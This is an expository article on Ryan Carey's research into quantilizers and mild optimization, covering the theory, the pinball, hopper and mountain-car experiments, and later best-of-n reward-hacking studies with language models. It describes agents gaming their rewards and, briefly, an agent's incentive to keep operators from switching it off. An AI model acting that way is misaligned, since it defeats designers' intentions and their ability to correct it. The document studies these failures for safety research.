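# Ryan Carey's work on quantilizers and the problem of mild optimization

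## Quantilizers, mild optimization and where Carey comes in

A quantilizer is a design for an AI agent that scores the actions a person might ordinarily take in its place and chooses at random from the top few per cent. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. She meant it for situations where the score leaves out something its designer cares about. Ryan Carey, who worked at MIRI shortly afterwards, asked in 2019 when a quantilizer gives a better guarantee than both an agent that copies what people do and one that picks the highest-scoring action.

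### Goals with something missing

AI researchers often model an ideal agent as an expected utility maximizer. A designer scores every outcome, and the agent takes the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. MIRI's *New paper*, the post announcing Taylor's article, includes her example of how this can go wrong. A maximizer trades on the stock market, and its score counts only the money it makes. If one trading plan earns slightly more than another but also causes a crash, the agent chooses the plan that causes the crash. It does so because the designer never specified that crashes are bad, not because it aims to cause one.

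Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), give reasons to doubt that such plans are rare enough for a maximizer to miss. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. A maximizer will accept any change in a variable that the objective ignores if the score rises even slightly, and people may care a great deal about some of those variables.

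Greater ability makes this worse. Suppose researchers train a program to play video games and reward it by its score. If the program finds a glitch that yields enormous scores, it will exploit the glitch and neglect the parts of the game that interested the programmers. A weaker program might never have found the glitch, so making a program more capable can make it a worse player by the programmers' standard. Researchers call it *specification gaming* when a program scores highly on the *explicit reward*, the score that the designer wrote down, but does badly by what the designer intended.

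### How a quantilizer chooses

Taylor's remedy keeps the faulty score but changes how the agent uses it. A quantilizer has a *base distribution*, which assigns a probability to each possible action and is meant to reflect ordinary behaviour. In Carey's work it comes from human demonstrations. The agent sorts the actions by explicit reward, keeps the top fraction *q*, and draws one at random from it, with more common actions more likely to be drawn. The fraction *q* is the agent's *leniency*. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 10% of ordinary actions. That 10% is a share of probability, so an action that people take half the time makes up half of the distribution by itself.

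Suppose human traders are equally likely to come up with any of 1,000 plans, and only the most profitable one would crash the market. A maximizer always picks that plan. An agent that imitates the traders picks it once in 1,000 runs, on average. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses at random from the 100 most profitable plans, so on average it picks the one that causes a crash once in 100 runs and one of the other 99 the rest of the time. Its risk of causing a crash is ten times the traders' risk, the maximum allowed by a general bound that Taylor proved.

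When *q* is 1, the agent keeps every plan and just imitates the traders. As *q* shrinks towards 0, the agent closes in on the highest-scoring plan in the base distribution, and in this example it crashes the market every time once *q* reaches 0.001. Even then, it chooses only among plans the traders might have carried out. A maximizer searching all possible plans could find worse ones that no trader would have thought of.

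MIRI therefore describes the quantilizer as something between a human and a maximizer. For example, an AI system with the goal of curing cancer could lower cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. If the base distribution gives that strategy a very low probability, a quantilizer is unlikely to adopt it, even if it scores highly on an imperfect measure. This protection depends on having a trustworthy base distribution, which is hard to obtain.

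### Trying only as hard as necessary

In a 2016 report, Taylor and her colleagues placed the quantilizer within the wider problem of *mild optimization*, which is how to design systems that don't optimize more than they have to. It is the seventh of the report's eight research topics. They want an agent to achieve its goal pretty well, with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever enough without being as clever as possible.

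Asking an agent for less, say 1,000 paperclips instead of as many as possible, doesn't make it optimize mildly. A maximizer with this goal may still use every resource it has to make sure that it made 1,000 and that its sensors had no faults. It is now maximizing the probability of success, which it can nearly always raise a little further. Taylor made the same point about a sandwich-making robot in a 2016 talk, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. Simply making the sandwich might succeed 99.9% of the time, but a person could always switch the robot off. A policy that makes such interventions less likely might raise the figure to 99.9999%, which gives the robot a reason to work against its operators even though the task is modest.

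Penalizing side effects doesn't solve the problem of mild optimization either. Taylor and colleagues treat such penalties, which they call *impact measures*, as a separate topic, and they imagine an agent that responds to one by devoting all its resources to keeping bystanders from noticing it. MIRI distinguished the two ideas in *New paper*, its July 2016 post announcing the report on the machine-learning agenda. An impact measure limits how much change a system will decide to cause, whereas mild optimization limits the resources that go into the decision.

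Another approach is satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea of accepting any option that is good enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested building AI agents on this principle in *Superintelligence* (2014). It would work well if the agent found easy plans before extreme ones, but the rule doesn't ensure that it will. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system asked to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% probability of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. That plan may well clear the threshold, and the search would then stop. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw. A satisficer might also build a maximizer to do the job, since maximizing is a very effective way to clear a threshold.

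MIRI presents quantilization as a way of making satisficing precise. A satisficer's threshold doesn't determine which of the passing plans the agent will take, whereas a quantilizer's base distribution determines how likely each one is. A plan that is very rare in ordinary behaviour therefore stays fairly rare in the quantilizer's behaviour, unless *q* is tiny. The same is true of delegating to a maximizer, provided that such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution.

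Makeshift forms of mild optimization already existed when Taylor and colleagues wrote. Engineers stop training a model early so that it doesn't fit its training data too closely, and game designers limit how far ahead a computer player can search so that people enjoy playing against it. Many AI systems of the time were mild only because they were weak, and Taylor and colleagues expected that protection to fade as systems improved. They knew of no attempt to penalize excessive optimization directly, and they thought it was unclear how to do so because it was unclear how to measure optimization.

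They proposed three pieces of follow-up work:

- **A regularizer against excess optimization.** A regularizer is a penalty term that designers add to a system's objective. This one would penalize displays of high intelligence, and the hope is that the system would then reach its goal quickly and with little waste. A crude version might only make the system act stupidly.
- **Test environments with exploitable glitches.** These would resemble classic Atari games, with bugs that some particularly clever sequence of actions could exploit. Researchers could then compare methods for scoring well while leaving the bugs alone. Carey's 2019 experiments include a modified Atari pinball game in much this spirit.
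- **Quantilizers for cases where the base distribution is hard to specify.** Taylor and colleagues regard this difficulty as the main problem with quantilizers. A random action from the top 1% has to be likely to solve the task, while a random action from the whole distribution still has to be safe.

They also thought mild optimization depended on another of their eight topics, removing an agent's incentives to gather resources and protect itself. An agent that can acquire more computing power, or pass its work to an outside process, may not stay mild for long.

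### What became of the agenda

The 2016 report was a departure for MIRI. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) had laid out the institute's older programme. Most of it was about highly reliable agent design, a theoretical account of how an agent should reason and decide. Open problems in this area include how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, and what it should believe about mathematical statements it has had no time to prove. The paper also covered value specification, meaning how to state good goals, and error tolerance, meaning designs that stay safe when programmers make mistakes. MIRI lists mild optimization under error tolerance.

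The newer agenda focused on error tolerance and value specification, and tied both to machine learning. MIRI intended it to help most if advanced AI arrived fairly soon and developed fairly directly from existing techniques, whereas the agent foundations work made no assumption about either. MIRI (2016) announced that May that Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of the team, planned to spend most of their time on the new agenda for at least a year.

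Progress was slow. In *2017 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI rated its research from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) and classed most of the machine-learning agenda as either error tolerance or value specification. It had predicted a 3 in each for 2016, but gave itself a 1 for error tolerance and a 2 for value specification. For 2017 it predicted a 1 in both. These ratings are a rough measure of progress on mild optimization, since the categories are broader and the agenda was new for much of 2016. In the same period, senior staff came to expect human-level AI sooner, and MIRI began to move effort into exploratory research that it did not make public.

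By the end of the year MIRI (2017) had revised its categories and placed most of the machine-learning agenda under "robust delegation", the problem of handing work to another agent, such as an AI system, that one can justifiably trust. A year later, in *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI reported that it still thought the problems highly important, but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other work and had reduced its focus on them. The researchers on the agenda had moved on to other projects, on good terms. An expanded version of agent foundations remained a major focus.

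MIRI gave robust delegation a 4 for 2017, but the score seems to rest mostly on work outside the machine-learning agenda, namely progress on how an agent can trust its successors and a clearer understanding of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone optimizes for it. Goodhart's law is closely related to the problem that quantilizers address, but none of the public results MIRI picked out for that year is explicitly about mild optimization. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone at MIRI kept working on it privately, because MIRI had by then begun to withhold many of its results.

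### Carey's route to quantilizers

Carey trained as a doctor at Monash University in Australia, then took a master's degree in bioinformatics at Imperial College London. He lists on his CV a post as assistant research fellow at MIRI in 2016–2017 and a research internship in the same years at the Future of Humanity Institute, a centre at the University of Oxford. He was a research engineering intern at OpenAI in 2018. In November of that year he returned to the Future of Humanity Institute as a research fellow and stayed until July 2022.

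Carey's alignment paper closest to his time at MIRI is "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework". In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person knows the true reward and a machine has to infer it from what the person does. Supporters of the approach had argued in "The Off-Switch Game" that such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, since a person's wish to do so is evidence about the reward. Carey replied that the machine can lose this reason if its designers have made a mistake in its model of the reward. MIRI announced the paper while he was still on its staff, in the same newsletter issue that reported he was leaving to work with Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute. The paper appeared in a conference proceedings in 2018.

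Carey also worked with Taylor on the machine-learning agenda. In the written version of her talk, Taylor points readers to two research-forum notes they wrote together, one on learners that detect their own biases and one on repeated choices where some options are catastrophic. The first, *Online Learning 1*, develops an idea of Taylor's and does not involve quantilizers. A learner consults several experts, each of which proposes a correction to any prediction it is given. The learner then chooses the prediction that their weighted advice would leave unchanged. Over time, it does nearly as well as if it had followed the expert that turned out best.

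Carey published his results on quantilizers in 2019, when he was at Oxford. He posted the theory on a research forum in February. He gave a fuller treatment, with experiments, in "How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?", a paper for a workshop at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference.

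## What the theorems prove about quantilizers, imitation and optimization

Comparing a quantilizer's guarantee with an imitator's or an optimizer's requires specifying what the agent knows and what it has to guess. Carey (2019) does this in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* by defining a task he calls a *robust reward problem*.

### The robust reward problem

The problem has four parts: a set of actions A, the explicit reward U, the base distribution of human demonstrations D, and a set of possible *implicit rewards*. An implicit reward I is the difference between what the designer wants and what they wrote down, so an action's true performance is U + I. The agent knows U and D, but it knows only that I belongs to the set of possible implicit rewards. It must commit to a strategy S, which assigns a probability to every action.

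Carey ranks strategies by their *guarantee*, the lowest average true performance a strategy can have across all the implicit rewards still possible. This is the average true performance the strategy would have if an adversary saw it and then picked the worst of those implicit rewards.

An unrestricted adversary could ruin any strategy, so Carey adds a condition on the demonstrations. They are *k-adequate* if the average of I under D is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out the mistakes they keep making. If k is 0.5, ordinary behaviour loses at most half a point on average through things the score misses. Because the condition limits only the average, demonstrations in which one action in a thousand loses 500 points are still 0.5-adequate if the other 999 lose nothing.

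### When hidden benefits have a cap

All of a quantilizer's guarantees follow from the fact that it takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the demonstrators do. An action above the cutoff gets probability exactly D(a)/q. An action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability, which is never more than D(a)/q. For example, with ten equally common actions and q = 0.25, the best two get probability 0.4 each and the third gets 0.2.

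Now suppose that no action's implicit reward exceeds some cap c, which is zero or more. Call c − I the action's shortfall. Shortfalls are never negative, and k-adequacy means that they average at most c + k under D. Since the quantilizer multiplies no action's frequency by more than 1/q, its own average shortfall is at most (c + k)/q. Its average implicit reward is therefore at least c − (c + k)/q. Adding the explicit reward and rearranging gives Carey's formula:

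guarantee = average U under the quantilizer − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

The k/q term covers hidden harm, which the quantilizer may magnify by a factor of up to 1/q. The last term covers hidden benefits that may come from some of the demonstrators' common actions and offset harm elsewhere. A quantilizer that drops those actions loses these benefits.

No other strategy has a better guarantee than the best quantilizer. To see why, take any strategy S that uses only demonstrated actions, and find the action a* that it overuses most compared with D. Say that S takes a* 1/q times as often as people do. The adversary gives every other action the maximum, c, and gives a* a loss just big enough to pull the average under D down to −k:

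I(a*) = −(k + (1 − D(a*))c) / D(a*)

The average implicit reward of S is then −k/q − c(1 − q)/q, the same as the figure in the quantilizer's guarantee. So S could do better than the quantilizer only by getting more explicit reward. But S also takes no action more than 1/q times as often as D does. Under that limit, an agent gets the most explicit reward by assigning as much probability as allowed to the action with the highest explicit reward, then to the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. An agent that does this is a q-quantilizer.

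A strategy that uses an action no demonstrator ever takes has no guaranteed limit on its loss, because the adversary can assign any loss to that action without changing the average under D. An ordinary maximizer that searches beyond the demonstrations has this problem.

Taylor proved the guarantee and its optimality for c = 0, the case where anything the score leaves out can only do harm. Carey extended both theorems to caps above zero. He credits Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, with the link between Taylor's results and the guarantee on total performance. Varying q produces quantilizers that achieve every efficient trade-off between explicit reward and guaranteed implicit reward, so one of them must have the highest guaranteed sum. *Quantilization*, a topic page on the LessWrong forum, dates Kosoy's posts on quantilizers to April 2018, ten months before Carey's.

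### An example with ten actions

The theorems don't determine which q is best, and the best choice may be plain imitation. Suppose demonstrators take ten actions equally often, the actions have explicit rewards from 1 to 10, and k = 0.5.

| Leniency q | Average U | Guarantee, c = 0 | Guarantee, c = 1 | Guarantee, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
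| 0.3 | 9 | 7.33 | 5 | −4.33 |
| 0.1 (top action only) | 10 | 5 | −4 | −40 |

With c = 0, the best choice is q = 0.3. Keeping three actions gives a guarantee of 7.33, and adding the fourth would lower it because that action scores only 7. In general, adding another action raises the guarantee as long as its explicit reward plus c is higher than the current guarantee. With c = 1, the best guarantee drops to 6, which any q from 0.5 to 0.6 achieves.

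Above c = 4, imitation is best. The formula implies that a quantilizer beats imitation only if k + c is smaller than the gap between the demonstrators' average explicit reward and their lowest, which here is 5.5 − 1 = 4.5. If all the actions score about the same, departing from D gains little, and even a small k is enough to keep a quantilizer from beating imitation.

To choose the best q, a designer therefore needs a decent estimate of k and c. If the designer assumes c is 0 but the demonstrators lose 2 points on average, the 0.3-quantilizer's guarantee is 2.33, below the imitator's 3.5.

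In the forum post, Carey more or less rules out optimization whenever k is above zero, because the k/q term grows without limit as q shrinks. This is right when the actions form a continuum and the explicit reward has a maximum, but it can fail with a short list of actions. In this example, people already take the 10-point action a tenth of the time, so if k were 0.05, k/q would be only 0.5 for taking that action alone. That would guarantee 9.5, more than any wider choice.

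### When hidden benefits have no cap

Carey's new cases remove the cap. In one of them, the implicit reward has no upper limit but never falls below −c, so c is now a limit on hidden harm. An optimizer is then guaranteed at least max U − c, since its chosen action can lose at most c. An imitator is still guaranteed at least the average U under D, minus k. Carey shows that the better of these two guarantees is the best available.

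Here the adversary instead finds the action that S most underweights relative to D and gives it a large hidden benefit. This raises the average under D, which lets the adversary give the worst allowed value, −c, to the actions that S overweights. Formally, let λ be the lowest ratio of S(a) to D(a) among demonstrated actions. Then S is a mixture that imitates D with probability λ and otherwise follows a strategy that avoids the most underweighted action. The adversary limits the imitating part to its usual guarantee and the rest to at most max U − c. A weighted average of two numbers can't exceed the larger, so S can't beat both pure strategies.

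Carey's statement of this theorem is too strong. It caps every strategy's worst case at the smaller of the two figures, but his proof supports only a cap at the larger. In the example with ten actions, when c = 2, optimizing guarantees 8 and imitating guarantees 5, so optimizing exceeds the smaller figure. When c = 6, optimizing guarantees 4 and imitating still guarantees 5, so imitating exceeds it. Carey's conclusion that a quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1 is never the best choice still holds.

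The 0.5-quantilizer in this example ignores the bottom five actions. If c = 2, the adversary can add 1 point to each of those and subtract 2 from each of the top five. The average change under D is −0.5, as k-adequacy requires, and the quantilizer gets 8 − 2 = 6, which is better than imitation but worse than optimization. If c = 6, it gets 2, which is worse than both.

Carey's last case puts no limit on the size of losses or gains, and only exact imitation has any guarantee. A strategy S that differs from D must take some action a more often than people do and another action b less often. The adversary can give a a loss of α/D(a) and b a gain of α/D(b). These cancel on average under D but not under S, so the adversary can make S's expected score as low as it likes by raising α. With α = 100, the 10-point action loses 1,000 and the 1-point action gains 1,000. An imitator's average score doesn't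 change. The 0.5-quantilizer takes the first action a fifth of the time and never takes the second, so it loses 200 on average.

Carey has no theorem for implicit rewards with limits on both sides.

### Schemes that mix imitation with reward

Quantilizing is one way to combine imitation with optimization. Most published methods instead add the two objectives, rewarding an agent both for scoring well and for behaving like the demonstrators. Carey argues that such methods can incur arbitrarily severe losses, though he notes that their designers weren't trying to protect against a faulty reward.

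His argument applies to any scheme that always picks one rare action. Suppose we add an eleventh action to the ten, one that scores 30 and that people take one time in a million. An agent that maximizes U plus the natural logarithm of D(a) scores the new action at about 16.2 and the old favourite at about 7.7, so it always takes the new one. With k = 0.5 and c = 0, its hidden loss could average 500,000. If the action were rarer, the possible loss would grow in proportion, but the penalty for rarity would grow only logarithmically. A 0.3-quantilizer's hidden loss can't average more than 1.67, however rare the action is.

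The claim doesn't extend to every mixture. A common one penalizes the agent for its *KL divergence* from D, the average logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability for an action and D's. Developers use this penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of tuning chatbots. If the agent may randomize, the best policy under the penalty takes each action with probability proportional to D(a) × exp(U(a)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. No action's frequency can then rise, relative to D, by more than a factor of exp((max U − min U)/β). If U has a finite range, this bound is finite and doesn't depend on how rare the action is. The adversary's damage is also limited, provided hidden benefits have a cap.

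The limit may still be too loose to help. With β = 1, the randomized policy takes the 30-point action more than 99.9% of the time, and its possible loss is nearly the same 500,000. The bound comes from the exponential formula and the limited range of U together. A small KL divergence alone does not give this protection. A policy could take a one-in-a-billion action 1% of the time and have a divergence of only about 0.15, even though that is ten million times the action's original rate.

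Taylor's and Carey's optimality theorem also means that a KL-penalized policy can't beat the best quantilizer in the setting with a cap. In the original ten-action example with c = 0, the KL-penalized policy with the best β (about 1.8) guarantees 6.55, while the quantilizer guarantees 7.33.

Best-of-n sampling comes a little closer. The agent draws n actions from D and takes the one with the highest explicit reward. Each draw has probability D(a) of being action a, so the probability that a is drawn at least once is at most n × D(a). Best-of-n therefore never takes an action more than n times as often as people do. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit, but best-of-n takes even the best actions less often than the limit allows. In the example, n = 4 works best and guarantees 6.75.

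### Limiting the squared error instead

Carey limits the faulty reward's average error, which allows a huge error on a rare action. Recent papers often limit its average *squared* error instead, or impose a similar condition on correlation, so the adversary can concentrate less error on rare actions. If the root-mean-square error under D is ε, an action with probability D(a) can have an error of at most ε/√D(a), whereas k-adequacy allows a loss of k/D(a).

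Against Carey's adversary, a strategy's safety depends on its most overused action, the one the agent takes most often relative to D. Against an adversary with a limit on squared error, safety depends on the average overuse, which the *chi-squared divergence* measures. This is the ratio of the agent's probability to D's, averaged over the actions the agent takes, minus 1. For a q-quantilizer it equals 1/q − 1, and the possible hidden loss grows as ε/√q.

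The new assumption also avoids Carey's result that only imitation is safe when implicit rewards have no limits. His adversary needed a huge loss and a huge gain that cancel on average. Their squares don't cancel, so the new assumption rules them out.

That is a strong assumption when the concern is a rare disaster. If one of the 1,000 equally likely trading plans causes a crash that costs 500 points, the average loss is 0.5, but the root-mean-square loss is about 15.8. For a 0.1-quantilizer, Carey's bound on the hidden loss is 5, which is exactly right, while the bound from squared error is 50.

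Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the explicit and true rewards have a correlation of r over the situations and actions that a base policy encounters. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy. Any new policy that stays within what the base policy sometimes does then improves true reward by at least:

(1/r) × (gain in explicit reward − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence))

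For the 0.3-quantilizer in the ten-action example, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees an improvement of about 0.61 standard deviations over imitation. At a correlation of 0.5, the bound is negative, so it does not guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues say that a positive bound may not always be attainable.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same assumption in a problem very like Carey's: choose the policy that does best against the worst true reward the correlation allows. They solve exactly for the adversary's choice of true reward. The penalty is again based on chi-squared divergence, minus the part that the gain in explicit reward accounts for. For the same 0.3-quantilizer and a correlation of 0.9, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.61 to about 0.70. Like Taylor and Carey, they find that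 nothing constrains the adversary where the base policy never goes, so the loss can be arbitrarily large.

These results suggest replacing the KL penalty in RLHF with a chi-squared penalty. When a policy takes an action more often than the reference policy does, the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, while the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. KL therefore penalizes a policy much less for overusing actions that are very rare under the reference policy. The difference may be small in practice. In an RLHF test by Laidlaw and colleagues, true reward started at 16.37 and reached 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the best KL penalty. Training with no penalty reduced it to 9.16.

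Laidlaw and colleagues argue that what the penalty compares matters even more in tasks with many steps. A policy for giving insulin can differ only slightly from the base policy at each step and still leave patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalize differences in the situations a policy reaches as well as in its choices, and they prove that almost no penalty on the choices alone can give a general bound.

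Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the squared-error assumption to a language model that drafts several answers and picks one with an imperfect reward model. They measure how far best-of-n falls short of some better policy. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that one is good, but it also gives the reward model more chances to err, and the bound on the resulting damage grows as ε√n. Even with the best n, the shortfall can shrink only as ε to the power 2/3, while the best possible method has a shortfall proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, the two shortfalls are roughly 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

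Best-of-n does nearly as well as any method if the policy it has to match never multiplies an answer's base probability by more than a modest factor. A quantilizer meets this condition, with a factor of at most 1/q, so best-of-n is weak mainly against policies that favour a few answers far more heavily.

Huang and colleagues also give a method that achieves the best possible rate and keeps its guarantee however many answers it draws. It applies a chi-squared penalty of strength β, and the resulting policy looks like a softened quantilizer. The policy discards answers that score below a threshold and multiplies each remaining answer's ordinary probability by an amount proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. No answer's frequency rises by a factor of more than about the range of the reward divided by β, whereas under a KL penalty the factor can be exponential in that ratio.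 By Carey's standard, in the ten-action example with c = 0, a policy of this shape can guarantee 7, which is more than the KL penalty or best-of-n and a little less than the quantilizer.

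## What Carey's three simulated tasks showed

In the 2019 workshop paper, Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: Mountain Car-RR, Hopper-RR and Video Pinball-RR. The suffix stands for "robust reward". Each task modifies a standard environment from OpenAI Gym, a library of test problems for reinforcement learning, so that the agent's reward differs from what the designer wants.

### The tasks and their exploits

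In Mountain Car-RR, a car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. True performance drops by 1 with every time step, so finishing sooner is better. The explicit reward at each step is how far right the car is. Reaching the flag ends the episode, and the reward with it, so a car can score more by stopping just short. The reinforcement learner learned to stay on the hill without reaching the flag.

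In Hopper-RR, a one-legged robot is meant to hop forwards. Its true performance is the length of the episode plus the distance the robot covers. The explicit reward, given at the end of the episode, is the robot's average forward lean at the ankle. This proxy has some basis, since people whose robots leaned further forward also tended to hop better. But the reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over.

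Video Pinball-RR uses an Atari game in which a player can trap the ball between the upper-right bumpers and keep it bouncing there indefinitely by nudging the table. The explicit reward is the game score, and the reinforcement learner trapped the ball. Carey supposes the designer wants a high score without this trick, so he defines true performance as the score minus a penalty proportional to the time the ball spends between those bumpers.

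Only pinball meets the condition for a quantilizer's guarantee, because its implicit reward is never above zero. Carey puts no limit on the implicit reward in the other two tasks, where plain imitation is the better choice according to the theory.

### How Carey built the agents

The theorems are about a single choice, but these tasks take many steps, so Carey treated a whole policy as one action and added up its rewards over an episode. He ranked human-played games by their total explicit reward, kept the top fraction *q*, and used behavioural cloning, which means he trained a neural network to predict the player's move in each situation. The trained network then played the game. The two baselines were an imitator, which was the same kind of network trained on all the games, and a reinforcement learner trained only on the explicit reward. He ran the agents with five random seeds.

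| Task | Reinforcement learner | Human games | Kept at q = 0.1 | Kept at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | SARSA | 901 | about 90 | about 9 |
| Hopper-RR | PPO | 3,835 | about 384 | about 38 |
| Video Pinball-RR | Rainbow | 380 | 38 | about 4 |

Carey and a student volunteer played the Hopper games in about four hours. The pinball games came from the Atari Grand Challenge, a public collection of human play.

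Carey chose SARSA, a fairly simple learning algorithm, because it drove the car well when he gave it the true reward. Its failure on the explicit reward is therefore good evidence of specification gaming. The evidence is less clear for PPO, a more modern algorithm, because an untrained hopper also falls over and PPO may have had very little training. Carey says it trained for 2,048 steps, though that is a common size for one batch and may not be the total. But he also reports that all three reinforcement learners reached a high explicit reward, so PPO had probably learned to lean.

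### Results

The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learner on true reward in all three tasks, but they clearly beat the imitator in only one of twelve comparisons (four values of *q* in each task). That was in Hopper-RR, where the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger *q* did not. In Mountain Car-RR and Video Pinball-RR, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey presents the scores in a chart without a table of numbers, so the exact size of these gaps is unclear.

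The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is misleading, since imitation is one of the baselines, and in Mountain Car and pinball it beat the reinforcement learner by more than quantilization did. For the same reason, beating the reinforcement learner isn't much evidence for quantilizing in particular. The case for quantilizing over imitation rests on a single setting in Hopper-RR, where the games with the most lean were also better by the true measure, and copying about 38 of them worked better than copying all 3,835.

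Pinball should have been the quantilizers' best task, since it was the only one with a guarantee. Their doing worse than imitation there doesn't contradict the guarantee, which is only a lower limit. In the other two tasks, the explicit reward rose as *q* fell, as it should when a network copies higher-scoring games, but in pinball there was no clear trend. A quantilizer accepts some risk of hidden harm in return for more explicit reward, and these agents didn't reliably get more. The result is therefore better evidence about how well the networks copied than about the theorem.

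Carey names two sources of error that could weaken the guarantees in practice. He had only a finite sample of human games, not the base distribution, and his networks copied that sample imperfectly. Both problems get worse as *q* shrinks. At *q* = 0.01, the pinball network had about four games to learn from. He didn't test the effects of the two errors separately.

The Hopper agents also departed from the theory in how they moved. Players could push each of the robot's three joints forwards, backwards or not at all. The network predicted these pushes, and the robot applied the average of the prediction. If half the players push a joint forwards and half push it backwards, the average is no push, which none of them chose. A true quantilizer would pick one of the pushes at random, and its guarantee doesn't cover actions that nobody took.

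The paper also has two small inconsistencies. The methods section gives the range of *q* as 0.125 to 0.5, but the results include 0.1 and 0.01, so the one clear success lies outside the stated range. Carey also credits 1,462 Hopper games to himself and 2,273 to the volunteer, which add up to 3,735 rather than 3,835. The 100-game difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

### Larger tests with language models

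With language models, researchers can avoid both of Carey's sources of error. They can draw as many answers as their budget allows and select among them without training a second network to copy them. In best-of-n sampling, the explicit reward is the score that a separate *reward model* gives each answer. In mathematics, the true reward can be whether the answer is right.

Best-of-n has the same limit on overuse as a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*, but is a little less selective. With *n* = 64, there is a 37% chance that none of the answers falls in the model's top 1/64, in which case best-of-n returns an answer the quantilizer would have excluded.

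*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) derives a method that comes closer. It draws *N* answers and returns one at random from the best *N*/*M*, where *M* is a number the developer fixes in advance. As *N* grows, this becomes a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*M*. Extra answers then make the selection more accurate without making it more extreme, whereas in best-of-n they do both. Sriraman and Block prove a guarantee about how often the chosen answer would beat an ordinary one in a head-to-head comparison, and this guarantee doesn't get worse as *N* grows. They still expect most developers to use best-of-n, which does about as well if *n* is well chosen.

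When *n* is too large, accuracy can fall substantially. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model answer questions from three benchmarks and picked answers with the OASST reward model, trying values of *n* from 1 to 512.

| Benchmark | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
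| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

The reward model gave high scores to long, step-by-step explanations whether or not they were right. On one question about laundry, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers was a detailed calculation with a mistake in the middle. On another, it ranked a short, correct answer 976th. Yu and colleagues then added a penalty for answers unlike the language model's usual ones, which kept accuracy on GSM8K at 81.1% with 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, the penalty worked best without the reward model, reaching 22.1% accuracy.

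How far it is safe to optimize depends heavily on the reward model, and a better one can eliminate the problem, at least over the range tested. Huang and colleagues used four reward models to choose among 8,192 answers from the same language model on GSM8K. With the smallest, OASST, accuracy ended 5.61% below the language model's ordinary level. With the other three, from smallest to largest, it ended 4.10%, 12.12% and 13.12% above that level.

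Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, looked for the point where true reward starts to fall. In one experiment they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and used a reward that was accurate except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. Even when this fault affected only the top 5%, a softer rule that picks at random but favours high scores achieved 10% higher true reward than best-of-n from about 50 samples onwards.

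They also ran a more realistic test, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and they trained small ones to reproduce its preferences, sometimes with a quarter of the training labels wrong. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell as *n* grew. In others, the small reward model was so misleading that the best policy was plain imitation, with no selection.

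Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true reward can change direction at most once as *n* grows, but this is too strong. If an answer is right only when its score falls between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, accuracy rises from about 9% at *n* = 1 to 71% at *n* = 25, falls to 10% at *n* = 1,000, and rises again to 99% at *n* = 50,000. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a more careful version in *Whether or Where?*. They show that true reward under best-of-n can't change direction more often than the curve of average answer quality against score rank does.

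A quantilizer's average true reward is the average height of the same curve over the top fraction *q*. As a warning sign, Gui and colleagues measure how much better the top-ranked answers are than the average answer. This difference is exactly what a quantilizer gains over imitation. They had a Qwen model write 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and scored them with the reward model Tulu. When they gave Tulu the question along with each answer, its top 1% of answers were right 5.4 percentage points more often than average. The top 1% were right 3.1 points less often than average when they hid the question. A 0.01-quantilizer would therefore have beaten imitation in the first case and lost to it in the second. With the question hidden, best-of-n peaked at four samples and had lost about six points by 256.

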